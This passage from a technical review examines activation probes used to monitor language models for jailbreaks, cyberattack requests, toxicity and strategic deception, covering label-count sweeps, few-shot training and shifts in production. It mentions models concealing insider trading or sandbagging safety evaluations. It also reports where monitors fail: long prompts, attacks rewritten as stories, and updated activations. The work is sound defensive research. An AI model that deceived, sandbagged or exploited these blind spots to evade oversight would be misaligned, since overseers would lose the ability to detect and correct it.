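Suppose the strongest direction has a variance of 1, the next 1/4, the next 1/9 and so on. With 1,000 examples and C = 1, the shares for all 4,096 directions add up to about 24. The probe then has about as much freedom as one with 24 weights, so it can't fit 1,000 random labels.

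The penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations. If a developer multiplies them by 50, so that their average variance is about 1, the shares add up to about 1,090. That exceeds the number of examples, so the same penalty hardly restrains the probe. Rescaling is common. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes rescaling each of 2,560 activations before fitting probes with C = 0.1. A weak penalty may also leave some of the peak. In a linear regression analysed in *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* (2023), a small penalty kept the error finite at the threshold but left a distinct peak.

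### A sweep through the threshold

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models, varying the number of labels from 32 to a million, a range that crosses the threshold. They used six tasks, including detecting jailbreaks and false statements. Each task consists of pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label, so a probe can't rely on the general topic.

They measured error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On false statements, a smooth curve described the error of one kind of probe well:

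error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, N is the language model's size in billions of parameters, and B is a constant fitted for each model family. The floor is the error with unlimited labels, and it falls as the language model grows. In the Qwen2.5 family, the error with a million labels was 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.056 for the largest.

This curve can only fall as labels are added. Wu and Wei report no peak, but their experiment could easily have missed one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their simplest probe has 3,584 weights, so its threshold for random labels would be at 7,168 examples. They tested ten label counts spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with none between about 3,200 and about 10,000. They also penalised large weights and added no wrong labels. The fitted curve for this probe differed from the measured errors by 0.025 on average,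 enough to hide a small peak.

According to Wu and Wei, only one of five earlier probe studies varied the number of labels. A better test would use many more label counts around the threshold, with and without a penalty, and reverse some training labels as in the sweeps proposed for reward models and guard models. It would need far less compute than those sweeps, because probes take so little to train.

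### Very few harmful examples

Developers may have thousands of harmless examples but only a handful that show the behaviour they want to detect. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compares training on 1 to 10 positive examples with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negative examples available. The tasks were detecting spam emails, with Gemma-2-9b and 1,750 negative examples, and detecting dishonest answers, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 340 negative examples. The linear probes used C = 1 and gave both classes equal total weight.

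For the five best probe designs, the additional negative examples raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The gains almost disappeared when there were 50 to 150 positive examples. Gemma-2-9b has 3,584 activations per layer, so a linear probe could still fit any labelling of even the larger spam sets. Adding examples moved the probes closer to the interpolation threshold without visible harm in these experiments.

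The benefit of additional negative examples was less clear on new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the additional examples changed AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points.

They also asked a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the number this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of the generated text.

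### Detecting new kinds of deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains responses to short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Their probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They consider this insufficient as a robust defence.

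Results were much weaker on a smaller model. For *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a penalised probe on the role-playing data, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tried to improve it by restricting it to a few principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. The table gives AUROC on the two harder tests:

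| What the probe reads | Report on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 14 components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Performance in the last row nearly matches that of probes trained directly on the new kind of deception. The weights came only from role-playing data, but the researchers used labelled examples of the new deception to choose the components. A developer facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have those labels. The result shows that useful directions exist among the top 100 components and that ordinary training doesn't favour them.

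Choosing the components with the most variance or the largest weights in the original probe did not work on these two tests. So the strongest directions are not always the ones that transfer, although theories of benign overfitting under covariate shift assume they are. For the middle row, a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This method needed no data from the new domain and closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging.

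A cruder probe can also transfer better. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared class means with fitted linear boundaries on nine language models, combining scores from all layers. On familiar benchmarks, the fitted boundaries had an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.911 for class means. But class means separated safe and unsafe prompts more reliably on the hardest benchmarks left out of training.

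A larger language model may not remove the problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports results for a single direction fitted to several data sets and tested on one left out. As the language model grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC on familiar data rose from 0.849 to 0.869. On the data left out, it rose from 0.728 to 0.761 at 3 billion parameters and then stopped improving. Wu and Wei's falling error floor therefore can't be assumed to hold for unfamiliar data.

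### Long prompts and other shifts in production

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories. Over 1,000 epochs of training, they saw little or no overfitting on validation data.

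| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 70% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 2% | 43% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 3% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3% | 2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 5% | 11% | 28% | 1.7% |
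| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6% | 9% | 21% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. If 100 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they make up 1/9,000 of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but in a long prompt the harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. The rolling attention probe computes this weighted average within every ten-token window and keeps the highest. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, found another design that works on long prompts.

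When a probe judges a text by its highest score, a longer text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One linear probe that used the peak of a moving average missed 2% of long attacks but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the cost. None of the new designs solved the problem of disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain.

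Anthropic's researchers had earlier used moving averages for the same reason. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers for one epoch on about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. On unseen jailbreaks, a linear probe with a moving average did about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% as much compute to run as the main model.

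They also retrained the last 1 to 16 layers of the main model as a classifier and found no clear trend with the number of layers, whereas unfreezing one block had created a peak in Dar and colleagues' image experiments. The retrained classifiers had a much higher validation loss than fully trained models that performed equally well on the unseen jailbreaks, so a developer who chose by validation loss would have underrated them.

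### When the language model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a language model, and updating the model can change those activations even if users' prompts stay the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes for toxicity detectors. They trained penalised logistic classifiers on embeddings, which are vectors of about a thousand activations scaled to unit length, and then perturbed the embeddings of the test comments.

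AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifiers assigned more than 80% confidence to 72% of their wrong predictions. Random changes to an embedding can push a score across the decision boundary, but they do not systematically move it closer to the boundary, so confidence stays high. An operator who monitored only confidence could miss the failure.

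The disturbance was larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They say the collapse followed a change of 2% of the embedding's length, or about 1 degree. In the random version, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 activations, which adds up to a vector about 0.6 long and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They report a similar collapse from moving every embedding slightly in one fixed direction. That is hard to explain, because such a move adds nearly the same amount to every score and barely changes the order of the scores.

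The experiment also did not use a real model update, and some updates may do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes can still work after a model is distilled.

The size of a probe's weights affects how much noise it can tolerate. If each activation has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the resulting noise in the score has a standard deviation of σ times the length of the weight vector. A probe that has used large weights to fit wrong labels would therefore be less tolerant of noise than a penalised probe with the same average gap between the scores of the two classes. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update and checking it on newly labelled examples.
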